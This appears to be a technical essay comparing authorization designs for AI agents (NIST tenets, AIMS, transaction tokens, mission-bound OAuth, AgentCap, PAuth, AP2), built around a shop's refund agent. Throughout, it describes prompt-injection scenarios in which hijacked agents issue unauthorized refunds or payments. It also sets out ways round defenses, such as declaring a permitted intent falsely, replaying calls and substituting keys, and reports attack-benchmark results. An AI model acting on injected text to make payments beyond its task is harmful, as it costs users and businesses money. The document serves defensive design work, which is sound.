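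NIST (2026) followed in September with final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organization MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes the ten tenets. They would give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also call for separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. On this account, stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that are always the same for the same input.

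According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, and the project is meant to close the gap. The project is at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes a published summary of the comments and an invitation to send more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.) So NIST agrees with the AIMS group about where to start, but it hasn't called the existing standards sufficient.

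### The step from mission to permission

Kasselman and colleagues write that an Agent Identity Management System gives the right agent access to the right resources at the right time "for the right reason". The design has a mechanism for the agent, the resources and the time, but one for the reason is harder to find.

The July draft calls the task or objective an agent will pursue its *mission*. A user, a system or another agent gives the agent its mission, usually in ordinary language. Before the agent requests any authorization, a planning step should translate the mission into the resources and permissions it requires. Kasselman and colleagues declare this translation out of scope, and the rest of their section on authorization assumes it has already been done.

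For the shop, the outcome depends on how the planner turns the instruction into a permission. If the instruction to refund 40 euros on order 1182 becomes a permission for exactly that refund, existing standards can carry the permission, protect it and record its use. But the standards will also carry a broader permission to "create refunds" if the planner is careless or misled, because the authorization server receives a proper request from an authenticated agent and has no copy of the mission to compare it with.

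The draft gives no separate reason for leaving out translation. It leaves out policy, the rules that each organization sets for its agents, because these depend so heavily on the deployment, its risks, and local governance and regulation that a common format isn't worth standardizing there. The same reasoning plausibly applies to missions. A hospital and a shop can use the same signed token, but they are unlikely to turn instructions into permissions in the same way.

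The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records further reasons that co-authors Pieter Kasselman and Brian Campbell gave when they presented the work to the WIMSE group in June. Kasselman argued that identity has to come first, because nobody can reason about what an agent may do without knowing which agent it is. He saw a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols out of fear and uncertainty, although AI is still software. He also wanted to leave room for the several authorization systems that organizations tend to run already. Campbell pointed out that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases, for which guidance now exists. Designing a new protocol from scratch means giving up that guidance, and the designers may have to rediscover the edge cases through attacks.

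These are good reasons for a standards group to keep its document short, but they are less help to the shop, which can't declare the translation out of scope. Lombardo's rules for the work were to reuse whatever exists and to call out anything new as a gap. He lists several gaps, such as approval in the middle of a task and the use of transaction tokens across organizations, but not the translation of missions. It probably belongs on the list, because without it the term "assembly gap" makes the remaining work sound like a routine job of connecting existing parts.

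Members of the working group had different doubts. Yaron Sheffer, who firmly supported taking on the work, told the June meeting that the draft felt "more like shopping list of standards", and that it wasn't clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together, especially for authorization. This matters because the draft's whole purpose is to fit existing standards together. According to the IETF minutes of the next meeting, in July, one participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads, and a third doubted that every agent is a workload. Several others spoke in favor, and the chairs concluded that there was enough support to put adoption to the group.

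The dispute over definitions matters less for the refund than it may seem. Treating the agent as a workload gives the payment service a reliable name for the agent, a key that a thief can't easily copy, and a person to ask when something looks odd. Companies that still run their agents on shared API keys would gain more from adopting these standards than from any new invention. They would still need another way to turn the employee's message into a permission. Kasselman and colleagues credit Karl McGuinness's posts on shaping a mission before authorization, and proposals such as Mission-Bound Authorization would have the authorization server record the approved mission.

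## Second view: the credential should name the approved task

Under the AIMS draft, an authorization server can issue a token without any information about the task the token is for. Some engineers would rather have a person approve the task first, keep a record of it, and issue only credentials that refer to that record.

Their case is strongest for agents that work for a long time. Suppose the complaint about order 1182 takes three days because the shop wants the damaged parcel back before it pays. The agent renews its tokens dozens of times. On the second day the employee settles the matter by phone and forgets about the agent. On the third day its tokens are still valid and its calls are within their scope, although nobody wants the refund anymore. McGuinness (2026) describes this in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* as a secure credential for work that has "quietly become unauthorized".

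McGuinness's essay *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* argues that a continuous agent session can prove that the runtime survived, but not that the mission did.

### Transaction tokens

The most mature design of this kind records a single request rather than a whole task. It addresses a problem that predates agents. A refund request may pass through a gateway, a refund service, a ledger and a connection to the bank. If each program forwards the original access token, a compromised one can steal the token and use it elsewhere, or change the refund amount before passing the request on.

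Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the access token at the company's front door. (Kasselman also co-wrote the AIMS draft.) If the shop runs its own payment service, the refund would go like this:

1. The agent calls the shop's gateway with its access token and asks for a refund of 40 euros on order 1182.
2. The gateway sends the access token to a *transaction token service*, along with the purpose of the transaction and details such as the order and the amount.
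3. The token service checks the access token and decides whether this gateway may have a transaction token with these contents. If so, it signs one, with a scope no broader than that of the access token.
4. The gateway sends the new token to the refund service, and each program passes it on unchanged to the next.

The body of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "iat": 1796478600,
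  "exp": 1796478720,
  "txn": "c41b7e02-5a3d-4f0e-9d11-6be2f8a7c930",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "req_wl": "gateway.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "tctx": {
    "action": "refund",
    "order": "1182",
    "amount": "40.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The `tctx` claim, short for "transaction context", holds the details that must stay the same from one program to the next. The token service sets its contents and may add facts of its own, such as the customer's status. The `rctx` claim can hold circumstances such as the caller's network address. `req_wl` identifies the program that requested the token, and `txn` is the transaction's unique number. This token lasts two minutes, in line with the draft's limit of "minutes or less".

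Someone who steals the token can't change the amount from 40 to 400. The signature covers the amount, so any program that checks it will detect the change, and only the token service has the key to make a new signature. The thief can't extract the original access token either, because the draft forbids including it.

This protection works only if the refund service takes the amount from the token or compares it with the amount in the call. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require each program to check the signature, the company the token is for and the expiry time, but leave each program to determine whether the token authorizes the requested action. A poorly written refund service could verify a token for 40 euros and then pay the 400 euros specified elsewhere in the call.

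The thief could also present the token again unchanged and request a second refund of 40 euros. A program can prevent this by recording each transaction number until the token expires, though this is hard when many copies of the program run without shared memory.

For the support agent, the bigger problem is that the details are fixed only after it has made its call, when the gateway requests the token. If a customer's email has led the agent to wrongly request 400 euros on order 2207, the token service will sign a token for that request, and every program behind the gateway will preserve the error. The draft says that the requested scope must represent the transaction's "specific purpose or intent", but its example, "trade.stocks", names a kind of transaction rather than a reason for one.

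### The extension for agents

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds a claim called `agentic_ctx`. If the support agent handed the refund to a specialized refund agent, the claim would look like this:

```
"agentic_ctx": {
  "current_actor": "refund-agent",
  "originator": "support-agent",
  "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 }
}
```

The token service issues a replacement token when another agent takes over. It updates the current actor and adds one to the hop count, but keeps the originator the same. The refund service can then refuse requests that have passed through too many agents, or that began with an agent it doesn't trust. A company may add other facts to the token, such as the name of the model or a fingerprint of its system prompt. Raut forbids the token service from relying on an agent's own reports for anything that affects authorization.

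None of the required fields describes the task. The fields help an investigator identify which agents handled the 400-euro refund, but both agents could be the ones the shop expected.

*Transaction Tokens* is much further along in the IETF process than Raut's extension. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on it, and its latest version dates from 30 July 2026. In late November it was waiting for a write-up before going to the IETF's steering group, and the target for sending it was December. Raut's extension is an individual proposal that no working group had taken up, and its May 2026 version was set to expire on 23 November.

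### Why Rich Authorization Requests weren't enough for McGuinness

OAuth already has a format that could hold the employee's request before the agent acts. With Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396, a program sends a list of structured permissions called `authorization_details` instead of a scope. Each entry has a type, and the type determines which other fields it may contain. The shop could define one for refunds:

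```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "refund",
    "order": "1182",
    "amount": "40.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
]
```

The authorization server may grant all or part of this, and its response to the program lists what it granted. There is no central register of types, so the server and the payment service have to use the same definition of "refund".

If the payment service enforces these fields, it will refuse both of the wrong 400-euro refunds. So why would anyone want more? McGuinness answers in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, an earlier version of his design. He keeps the format but objects that it describes a permission and not the task behind it:

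- The permission belongs to one authorization. It doesn't create a record of the task that lasts through renewals and exchanges of tokens.
- The list has no identifier, so two tokens issued ten minutes apart for the same task have nothing in common to link them. This gets worse when two companies issue tokens for one task.
- The task itself has no status. An administrator can revoke a token, but can't mark the job as finished.
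- There is no standard fingerprint of what the user approved, which leaves an auditor to compare permissions with logs of what was on the screen.
- The agent's software writes the permission itself. McGuinness wants it to submit the task and have the authorization server work out the permission.

A shop could meet some of these objections by adding a task number to its own refund type, and McGuinness mentions proposals that link such permissions to tasks. The missing status is a more serious problem, because a task number in a token doesn't make the server stop issuing tokens when the task is over.

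### A mission from proposal to expiry

McGuinness's July 2026 draft makes the task an object that the authorization server keeps. Like the AIMS group, he calls it a *mission*. The process has seven steps:

1. The agent's software describes the task in a *Mission Intent*. This must contain a goal in ordinary language, the resources the task needs and an expiry time, and it may also propose exact permissions. The software sends it straight to the server and not through the user's browser, where someone might tamper with it.
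2. The server treats the proposal as untrusted and works out which permissions the task needs. It writes them in the format of Rich Authorization Requests.
3. A person logs in and reviews the permissions. Showing only the goal isn't enough, because nothing guarantees that the permissions match it.
4. If the person approves, the server saves a record of the mission and marks it as active. It also computes two *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the text behind them. One covers the task and the other the permissions.
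5. The agent requests tokens. Each contains some or all of the permissions and a `mission` claim with the mission's identifier, the server that approved it and the hash of the permissions.
6. The payment service checks each call against the permissions in the token. If it finds a limit that it can't enforce, it must refuse the call.
7. When the mission expires or someone revokes it, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens for it.

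The second step contains the translation that the AIMS draft left out. McGuinness specifies the form of the result but leaves the method to each organization. A server can narrow the permissions that the agent's software proposed. If it does, the same proposal and policy must always give the same result. The server can also generate permissions from the text of the goal, perhaps with a language model. McGuinness allows this but calls it the least portable and "most semantically fraught option".

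Here is the refund as a mission record, with shortened identifiers and hashes:

```
{
  "id": "msn_7QkT...",
  "issuer": "https://login.shop.example",
  "state": "active",
  "intent": {
    "goal": "Refund 40 euros on order 1182.",
    "resources": ["https://payments.shop.example/orders/1182"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z"
  },
  "authority_set": [
    {
      "type": "mission_resource_access",
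      "resource": "https://payments.shop.example/orders/1182",
      "actions": ["refunds.create"],
      "constraints": {
        "max_amount": { "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR" }
      }
    }
  ],
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:Jx4m...",
  "intent_hash": "sha-256:b0Ra...",
  "subject": { "iss": "https://login.shop.example", "sub": "employee-17" },
  "approver": { "iss": "https://login.shop.example", "sub": "employee-17" },
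  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "policy_version": "refund-policy:v3",
  "approval_event_id": "ape_2FdW...",
  "created_at": "2026-12-05T13:40:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z"
}
```

The order number is part of the resource's address because none of the draft's five standard constraints covers it. The amount has a standard constraint, `max_amount`, but it limits each action, not the total. The agent could refund 40 euros ten times and stay within the mission, unless the payment service had its own rule against it. The core design has no cumulative budget, though an experimental companion adds one. The server can limit how many tokens it issues for a mission, but the agent can make several calls with one token.

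The goal, "Refund 40 euros on order 1182," stays on the server, and the payment service receives only the permissions and a reference to the mission. An older payment service might support only scopes. It would then ignore the permissions, and the scope "refunds.create" would let the agent refund 400 euros. As with capabilities, the shop also has to block the agent's old permission, here by making the payment service refuse tokens without a mission.

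McGuinness writes that a mission "adds cost without benefit" when a job takes a single request, or when the credential lasts exactly as long as the task, so it may be more than this refund needs. A mission suits the three-day complaint better, because the agent has to look at photographs, wait for a parcel, pay the customer and write to them.

The draft is an individual proposal in its first version. McGuinness ended his series *Mission-Bound OAuth* by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth.

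### AgentCap's declared intent

In *AGENTCAP*, published in November, Suresh and Gao (2026) put a statement of purpose into the token itself and tested the system against attacks. AgentCap sits between an agent and its tools. The agent must request a token for each tool call. A policy engine decides whether to issue the token, and a gateway checks it before the call goes through.

For the refund, the token might contain the following:

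| Field | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique number |
| Agent | The support agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Refunds |
| Declared intent | "refund_customer" |
| Session | This conversation |
| Trust score when issued | 0.8 out of 1 |
| Time of issue | 13:40:00 |
| Expiry | 13:40:30 |
| Call budget | One call |
| Prerequisites | The agent must have permission to look up orders |
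| Forbidden combinations | Groups of permissions it may not hold together |
| Audit reference | The record of the decision to issue the token |

The trust score falls when the agent makes suspicious requests. With the default settings, three anomalies in a row lower it from 0.8 to 0.274, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's tokens and blocks it.

The declared intent does not by itself solve the payment service's problem, because the model supplies it. Before issuing a token, the policy engine checks that the intent is on a list of purposes allowed for the tool. In the paper's banking example, the tool for sending money accepts "pay_bill" and "send_payment". An agent sending money to an attacker can declare "pay_bill" and pass the check.

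When the agent uses the token, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation, remaining budget and agent, and whether its action and resource match the call. Suresh and Gao argue that including the declared intent prevents an agent from reusing a token for an unrelated purpose, but they don't describe any gateway check of that intent. So AgentCap compares the declared intent with the tool when it issues the token, but apparently never with what the call does.

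AgentCap also has a separate check on the contents of a call. A policy author can mark certain arguments as sensitive and label sources of text as trusted or untrusted. The policy engine refuses a sensitive argument if its value came only from untrusted text. Suppose the shop marks the order number and the amount as sensitive, and labels the employee's message as trusted and the customer's complaint as untrusted. The engine would refuse a refund of 400 euros on order 2207, because both numbers appear only in the complaint. This check resembles the tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed, but it tracks only values, so a false claim of damage could still lead to a refund on order 1182.

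Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The agents used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap:

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
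|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

On AgentDojo, these large reductions came with almost no loss in completed tasks under attack. Without any attack, AgentCap lowered the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the test and model. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't control, or used an argument or a source of text that the policy had failed to mark.

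Suresh and Gao ran each combination only once, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary. They also wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, although they froze the policies before the tests. A shop can read its tools' descriptions but not next month's requests, so it might well fail to mark an argument that turns out to matter.

The experiments don't show that declared intent contributed anything. Five smaller tests isolated other parts of the system, such as argument tracking, delegation limits and forbidden combinations, but none removed declared intent to see whether more attacks would succeed. Given how the checks work, argument tracking probably contributed much more than declared intent to stopping attacks.

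### Does a signed task show that the call serves it?

A signature on a task field proves that some server signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the field is backed by a mission record, an auditor can also establish who approved the task. Someone still has to compare a particular call with that task to find out whether the call serves it.

For the 40-euro refund, the payment service makes most of that comparison when it checks the order and the amount. This works because the permission contains nearly everything that matters about the task. But if the employee writes, "Sort out this week's complaints about damaged parcels," nobody can list the orders in advance. For such tasks McGuinness recommends limits that hold for every item, which here might mean refunds of up to 40 euros on orders from the past month. If one customer's email tricks the agent into refunding 40 euros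 on order 2207, whose parcel arrived in perfect condition, the payment service still pays, because the call is within those limits and carries a genuine reference to an approved mission.

McGuinness doesn't claim to prevent this. His non-goals include checking whether an action serves the mission's purpose, and he warns that "an active Mission can become ambient authority for individual consequential actions." He argues that enforcement belongs in a separate layer. The mission controls which tokens the server issues, and he considers that sufficient for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. An agent that takes consequential actions on its own also needs a program that evaluates each action just before it happens, which he specifies elsewhere.

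Splitting the work this way is reasonable, since OAuth has always left the final check to the service that receives the token. But a separate layer doesn't help if it has only the same limits to check. It would compare the refund on order 2207 with the 40-euro ceiling and the dates, and approve it. To refuse the refund, it would need information showing that the task was about damaged parcels and that this parcel wasn't damaged. McGuinness also acknowledges that his permissions can't control what an agent does with information. They can let it read secrets and write documents, but can't forbid it to write the secrets into the documents.

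The mission is still useful for expiry, because no token may outlast it and the server won't renew one after it ends. The token in PocketOS's files still worked when an agent came across it during an unrelated job. If Railway had used missions, and PocketOS had created one for a single change to its domains, that token would probably have expired by then.

Revocation also becomes more precise. When the employee settles the complaint by phone, they can revoke that one mission without finding its tokens, and the agent's other refunds continue, whereas disabling the service account would stop them all. But the cutoff isn't instant. If the agent obtained a five-minute token at 13:50 and the employee revokes the mission at 13:52, the token works until 13:55 unless the payment service checks the mission's status with the authorization server on each call.

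Both gains depend on the server refusing to issue tokens. A system that only adds a mission field to its tokens gets neither, and McGuinness says it must not claim to implement his design.

The reference itself is useful for audits. Suppose the authorization server had carelessly turned the employee's request into permission to refund any amount on any order. The 400-euro refund would go through, as it did with the service account. But if the payment service logged the mission's identifier, as McGuinness recommends, the log entry would lead to a record with the goal "Refund 40 euros on order 1182." An investigator could then see that the refund doesn't match, though only after the shop has paid. PAuth, a research design, would have the service make that comparison before it acts.

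## Third view: the service should check each operation against the task

The payment service pays the wrong refund because it never receives the employee's message. A mission reference or a purpose field gives it only a summary. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending it the message itself. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service reads the user's task, determines which calls should follow from it, and allows only those calls without asking the user.

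The name is short for "Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization". The authorization is implicit because the user never grants a separate permission. By submitting a task, the user authorizes only the calls that carry it out faithfully.

Sharma and colleagues put the check at the service because they assume that injected text or malware may have taken over the agent. The agent could then send any call, so the service can't rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. A user's trust in the agent doesn't give the service a reason to trust it. For example, some people buy a separate Mac Mini to run OpenClaw, an agent they host themselves, presumably because this feels safer, but it doesn't assure their bank that the agent is safe.

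### Kinds of action and operations

The argument begins with a distinction between an *operator*, a kind of action such as "transfer", and an *operation*, the action with its arguments, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". An OAuth scope covers an operator, while a task requires specific operations. A user who asks for only that transfer must therefore either allow the agent to make transfers in general or give up on the task.

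Narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to 500 dollars", look like the obvious remedy. Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why they fail:

- A call can have several arguments, and the number of possible scopes multiplies with each one.
- Amounts are continuous, so somebody has to cut them into ranges.
- Some values don't exist yet when the user grants the permission. If the task is to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, nobody knows the amount until the bank reports the balance.

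The first two reasons are weaker than they sound, because Rich Authorization Requests can already carry an exact payee and amount without anyone listing the combinations in advance. The third reason is stronger, because nobody can write a fixed amount into a permission if another company's server will supply the number later. Someone could wait for the number and then request an exact permission, but the user would have to approve each step as it came up.

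The researchers count general spending caps as access control, meaning rules that apply to every task. They use "authorization" only for what an agent may do for one particular task, and they expect services to use both.

The PAuth paper compares its system to an escrow company that handles a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector and the seller as the contract requires, without asking the buyer to approve each payment. After the closing, it can't send any more of the buyer's money. In PAuth, however, nobody trusts the escrow company, so each party reads the contract and checks the company's requests against it.

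### From a sentence to a rule

The paper's main example is a user who tells an agent: if the balance on my Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase bank account. PAuth handles this in five steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it. A proxy, a program between the agent and the services, sends the signed text to both banks with a description of the available tools.
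2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program.
3. Ordinary code, with no model involved, goes through the program and keeps only what affects the calls that this bank will receive.
4. More ordinary code turns the result into rules.
5. When the agent makes a call, the bank compares it with the rules. If the call matches one, the bank carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user.

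The researchers call the result of the third step a *natural-language slice*, after program slicing, an old technique for finding the parts of a program that affect one line. Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The first line shows where the balance must come from, and the second states the user's condition. The third describes the only transfer that Chase should expect, from the user's account to Citi's. If the user had also asked the agent to email a receipt, the program would include the email but Chase's slice would not, because the transfer doesn't depend on the email.

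The model must write its program in a small subset of Python. It may use tool calls, assignments, arithmetic, simple conditions and a few functions for searching lists, but no loops. If the program breaks these restrictions, the server lets the model try again up to twice. If the last attempt also breaks them, the server authorizes nothing for the task. The program's only purpose is to let ordinary code derive rules from it, and the server never runs it.

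The model runs once, when the user submits the task, and the later checks compare values without using it. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get the agent to send a bad call, but those instructions can't affect the comparison.

### Envelopes

Chase's rule depends on a balance that only Citi has. The agent reports that balance to Chase and may falsify it.

Citi therefore returns the balance in an *envelope*, which contains the value, an expression that records how the value was produced (here, a call to `Citi.getBalance`), and Citi's signature over both. The proxy attaches the envelope to the agent's later call to Chase. If another service uses the value to produce a new one, that service signs an envelope that records the whole chain.

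Suppose Citi reports a balance of 1,200 dollars. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides by four to get 300. It then allows a payment of 300 dollars to Citi without asking the user. If injected text causes the agent to request first a payment of 301 dollars to Citi, and then a payment to an account belonging to someone named John, neither request matches the allowed payment, so Chase asks the user about each exact payment.

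Envelopes can also enforce conditions that span several services. In another example from the paper, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop, but only if it costs less than 80 dollars, and to pay by bank transfer. The payment amount is not in the task. The bank's rule requires a signed product list from the shop, a cheapest item within the budget, a signed confirmation that the item was added to the cart, and a payment equal to the cart's total.

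For the support agent, "Refund 40 euros on order 1182" would become a rule that fixes the amount and the order number. The payment service would require the employee's confirmation before refunding 400 euros on any order. It would also require confirmation if the agent misread the order number and requested a refund on order 1128, because the service uses the employee's message directly rather than the agent's reading of it.

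The harder version of the task was to pay only if the parcel arrived damaged. If the shop's warehouse inspects returned parcels and its system can report the result, the condition becomes another check on a signed envelope. If the only evidence is the customer's email, a model has to interpret it. PAuth uses a placeholder that matches nothing for any value a model would have to produce during the task, so the payment service would presumably ask the employee. The attack that Rajani and colleagues described, in which a dishonest message changes a yes-or-no decision, would then at least reach a person before any money moved. For "Sort out this week's complaints about damaged parcels," a mission would let the agent pay anything within its limits, whereas PAuth would probably ask about every refund.

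### AuthBench

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks and attacks that Suresh and Gao also used. AuthBench has 100 tasks: 16 in banking, 19 in Slack, 40 in office work, 20 in travel and 5 in a new shopping category. They ran the full benchmark twice, once inside AgentDojo and once on OpenClaw, where the services were separate programs that exchanged envelopes over a network.

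The attack tests replayed the correct calls for each task and then added wrong ones, 634 in total. Some changed a sensitive value, such as the amount or the recipient. Others used a tool that the task didn't need or tried to skip a condition.

| | Tasks completed without a question to the user | Wrong calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks as first worded | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Tasks after rewording | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

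The results were the same on both platforms. PAuth never refuses a call on its own, so "blocked" means that the service asked the user, and the final outcome depends on the user's answer.

GPT-4.1 did most of the translation. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also translated parts of the benchmark, and all four models produced correct programs for every task they received. The average cost per task ranged from 0.2 cents with Gemini to 3.8 cents with Claude. Each service pays this separately, but only once per task. For a shop that would otherwise have an employee confirm each refund, the cost is negligible.

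The perfect score against wrong calls shows only that the comparison works. The researchers built those calls by departing from each task, and a service that compares exact values will catch any departure as long as its rule is correct. None of the calls was an attempt to corrupt the rule itself, and the three types don't include repeating a correct call.

The more informative result is that the models translated all 100 reworded tasks correctly, which two of the researchers confirmed by reading every slice. Even so, the two banking slices the paper prints in full, both from the same task, show how hard it can be to say what counts as a correct translation.

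In that task, a user who has just moved gives the new landlord's account number and the new rent, and asks the agent to update the standing orders. The printed rule searches for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. Someone who has just moved would more likely have one that pays the old landlord. The search would then find nothing, and the bank would ask about a legitimate change. The user also asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The rule takes the first matching payment among the ten most recent transactions and sends the money back to whoever made it. If two people had each sent 10.00, the rule might pick the wrong one, and the bank would pay without asking.

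### Who fills in the missing values

The 29 tasks that didn't go through as first worded lacked information a service would need for a rule. One was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. The reworded version gives her name (Dora), her email address and two channels.

Sharma and colleagues expect the agent to do this rewording. It can work out in advance which values would prompt a question, look them up, and write them into the task. The user then sees the new text with the added values highlighted, confirms it, and signs it.

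But PAuth treats this agent as untrusted. To find the missing value, the agent has to read Bob's message, a contacts file, or a customer's email, and an attacker may have written some of that text. If the agent puts the attacker's address into the task and the user signs, every service will derive a rule for that address and enforce it. The paper's trust assumptions include a user who carefully reviews every task. The researchers prepared the benchmark's reworded tasks, so the 100 out of 100 result doesn't measure whether an agent under attack would fill in the right values or whether a user would notice a wrong one.

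The researchers reply that PAuth reduces the user's work. Of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls and 26 need at least five. Without PAuth, a careful user would have to approve each call, including intermediate values that they never mentioned and may not recognize. With PAuth, the user reads one description. This is a fair point, and a highlighted email address in a short sentence is easier to check than the fourth pop-up in a row. But the researchers also argue that people who face too many approval requests switch on automatic approval, and a request to confirm a reworded task is also an approval request.

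### Objections and replies

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues answer that ambiguity is a separate problem from broad permissions. Even when the task is as clear as "Transfer exactly 100 dollars to Bob", OAuth gives the agent permission for every transfer. An agent can also read its interpretation back to the user before starting, as a travel agent does with an itinerary. Sharma and colleagues are right about OAuth, but PAuth can be precise only when the task is clear, and the refund of "that 10.00" was treated as clear.

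A mistranslation could also create a bad rule. The researchers reply that most mistakes would only cause an extra question, because a mistaken rule would let a bad call through only if it happened to match the attacker's account number or amount. This argument works for wrong values but is weaker for missing conditions. If the model left out "only if the balance is over 1,000 dollars", a hijacked agent could make the payment on a balance of 600 without any such coincidence.

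The paper also argues that nobody can inject instructions into the translating model, because it has no access to outside data such as web pages. But the model reads the tool descriptions from all the connected services, and these arrive through the proxy, which the design doesn't trust. The proxy also passes the services' public keys to one another. If it could replace Citi's key with its own, it could sign a false balance. The paper explains that the proxy can't forge an envelope without a service's private key, but not how Chase knows that a key belongs to Citi. Ordinary certificates could solve this, so it looks more like an omission in a prototype than a flaw in the idea.

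**Privacy.** Every connected service receives the text of the task. An employee who writes "Refund 40 euros on order 1182, and tell Legal that the customer is threatening to sue" also tells the payment service about the threatened lawsuit. Sharma and colleagues reply that this is unavoidable, because a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't seen, and the alternative is to trust the agent. They add that a service receives values from other services only when it needs them for its own checks, and that Chase sees the payment amount anyway. This answers the objection about sharing balances better than the objection about sharing task text that mentions a lawsuit. An agent could split the task into parts, but the user would then have to sign each one.

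**Repeated calls.** The researchers leave it to each service to stop an agent from replaying an authorized call from another session. They argue that a server that doesn't keep sessions apart has the same problem with human users. They also write that no permission remains after the task, but the check they describe doesn't record that a call has used up its rule. A second $300 payment would seem to match the rule as well as the first, and could go through unless Chase had its own protection against duplicates. The balance may also change between the reading and the payment, which the researchers also consider the banks' responsibility.

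Each service can adopt PAuth without waiting for the others, but a service that doesn't adopt it gets no protection. An organization can put a trusted program in front of such a service to make the checks and hold the service's OAuth token, but the protection then depends entirely on that program.

A service can also check operations without a model. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service compared every call with that list before acting. The agent could not write or extend the list. This avoids mistranslation, but someone has to write a list for every task, which is feasible in an experiment but much less so at a help desk.

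### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

The industry protocol most similar to PAuth is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in 2025 for agents that buy things. Its services check each purchase against documents called *mandates* rather than reading the task. A mandate records either the exact purchase that the user approved or the limits within which the agent may choose one.

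AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be *open*, meaning it contains limits, or *closed*, meaning it covers one final purchase. The merchant signs the final cart before either mandate can be closed, and both closed mandates contain a fingerprint of that cart. Nobody can move an approval from one cart to another without changing the fingerprint.

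| Document | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cart | The merchant | The items and their prices | The merchant, against its own copy |
| Open mandates | The user, or a trusted agent provider for the user | Limits, such as a maximum amount, and the agent's public key | The same parties as for the closed mandates |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user or provider, or the agent if the user is away | This cart | The merchant |
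| Closed Payment Mandate | The user or provider, or the agent if the user is away | Payment for this cart | The provider of the payment credential, the card network if there is one, and the merchant's payment processor |

In the first of two modes, the user is present, compares the final cart with the task and approves it. The services then confirm that nothing has changed since the approval. In the second mode, the user approves open mandates and leaves. The agent later finds a suitable cart and signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the services check that the purchase stays within the limits.

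AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, much as PAuth does. It requires services to make their checks in ordinary code, even if a language model handles their other communication, and it forbids language models on the "trusted surface", the screen where the user gives approval. UCP, a companion standard for online checkouts, adds another safeguard. According to its *AP2 Mandates*, the Checkout Mandate includes the merchant's entire signed response, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's.

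The weak point is how a request becomes a mandate. The shopping agent writes the mandate's contents, and the specification leaves the method out of scope, as the AIMS draft did with missions. To prevent two purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids the agent to present another mandate until it has received a rejection for the first. This rule offers little protection because only the agent, the potential attacker, has to follow it, so the services would have to keep track as well.

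AP2 is still under development. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added purchases in the user's absence. The number marks it as a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. On 28 April, FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed the protocol to it. A working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will develop it alongside Verifiable Intent, a related design from Mastercard and Google. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as a foundation that the group will still evaluate, so the eventual standard may differ.

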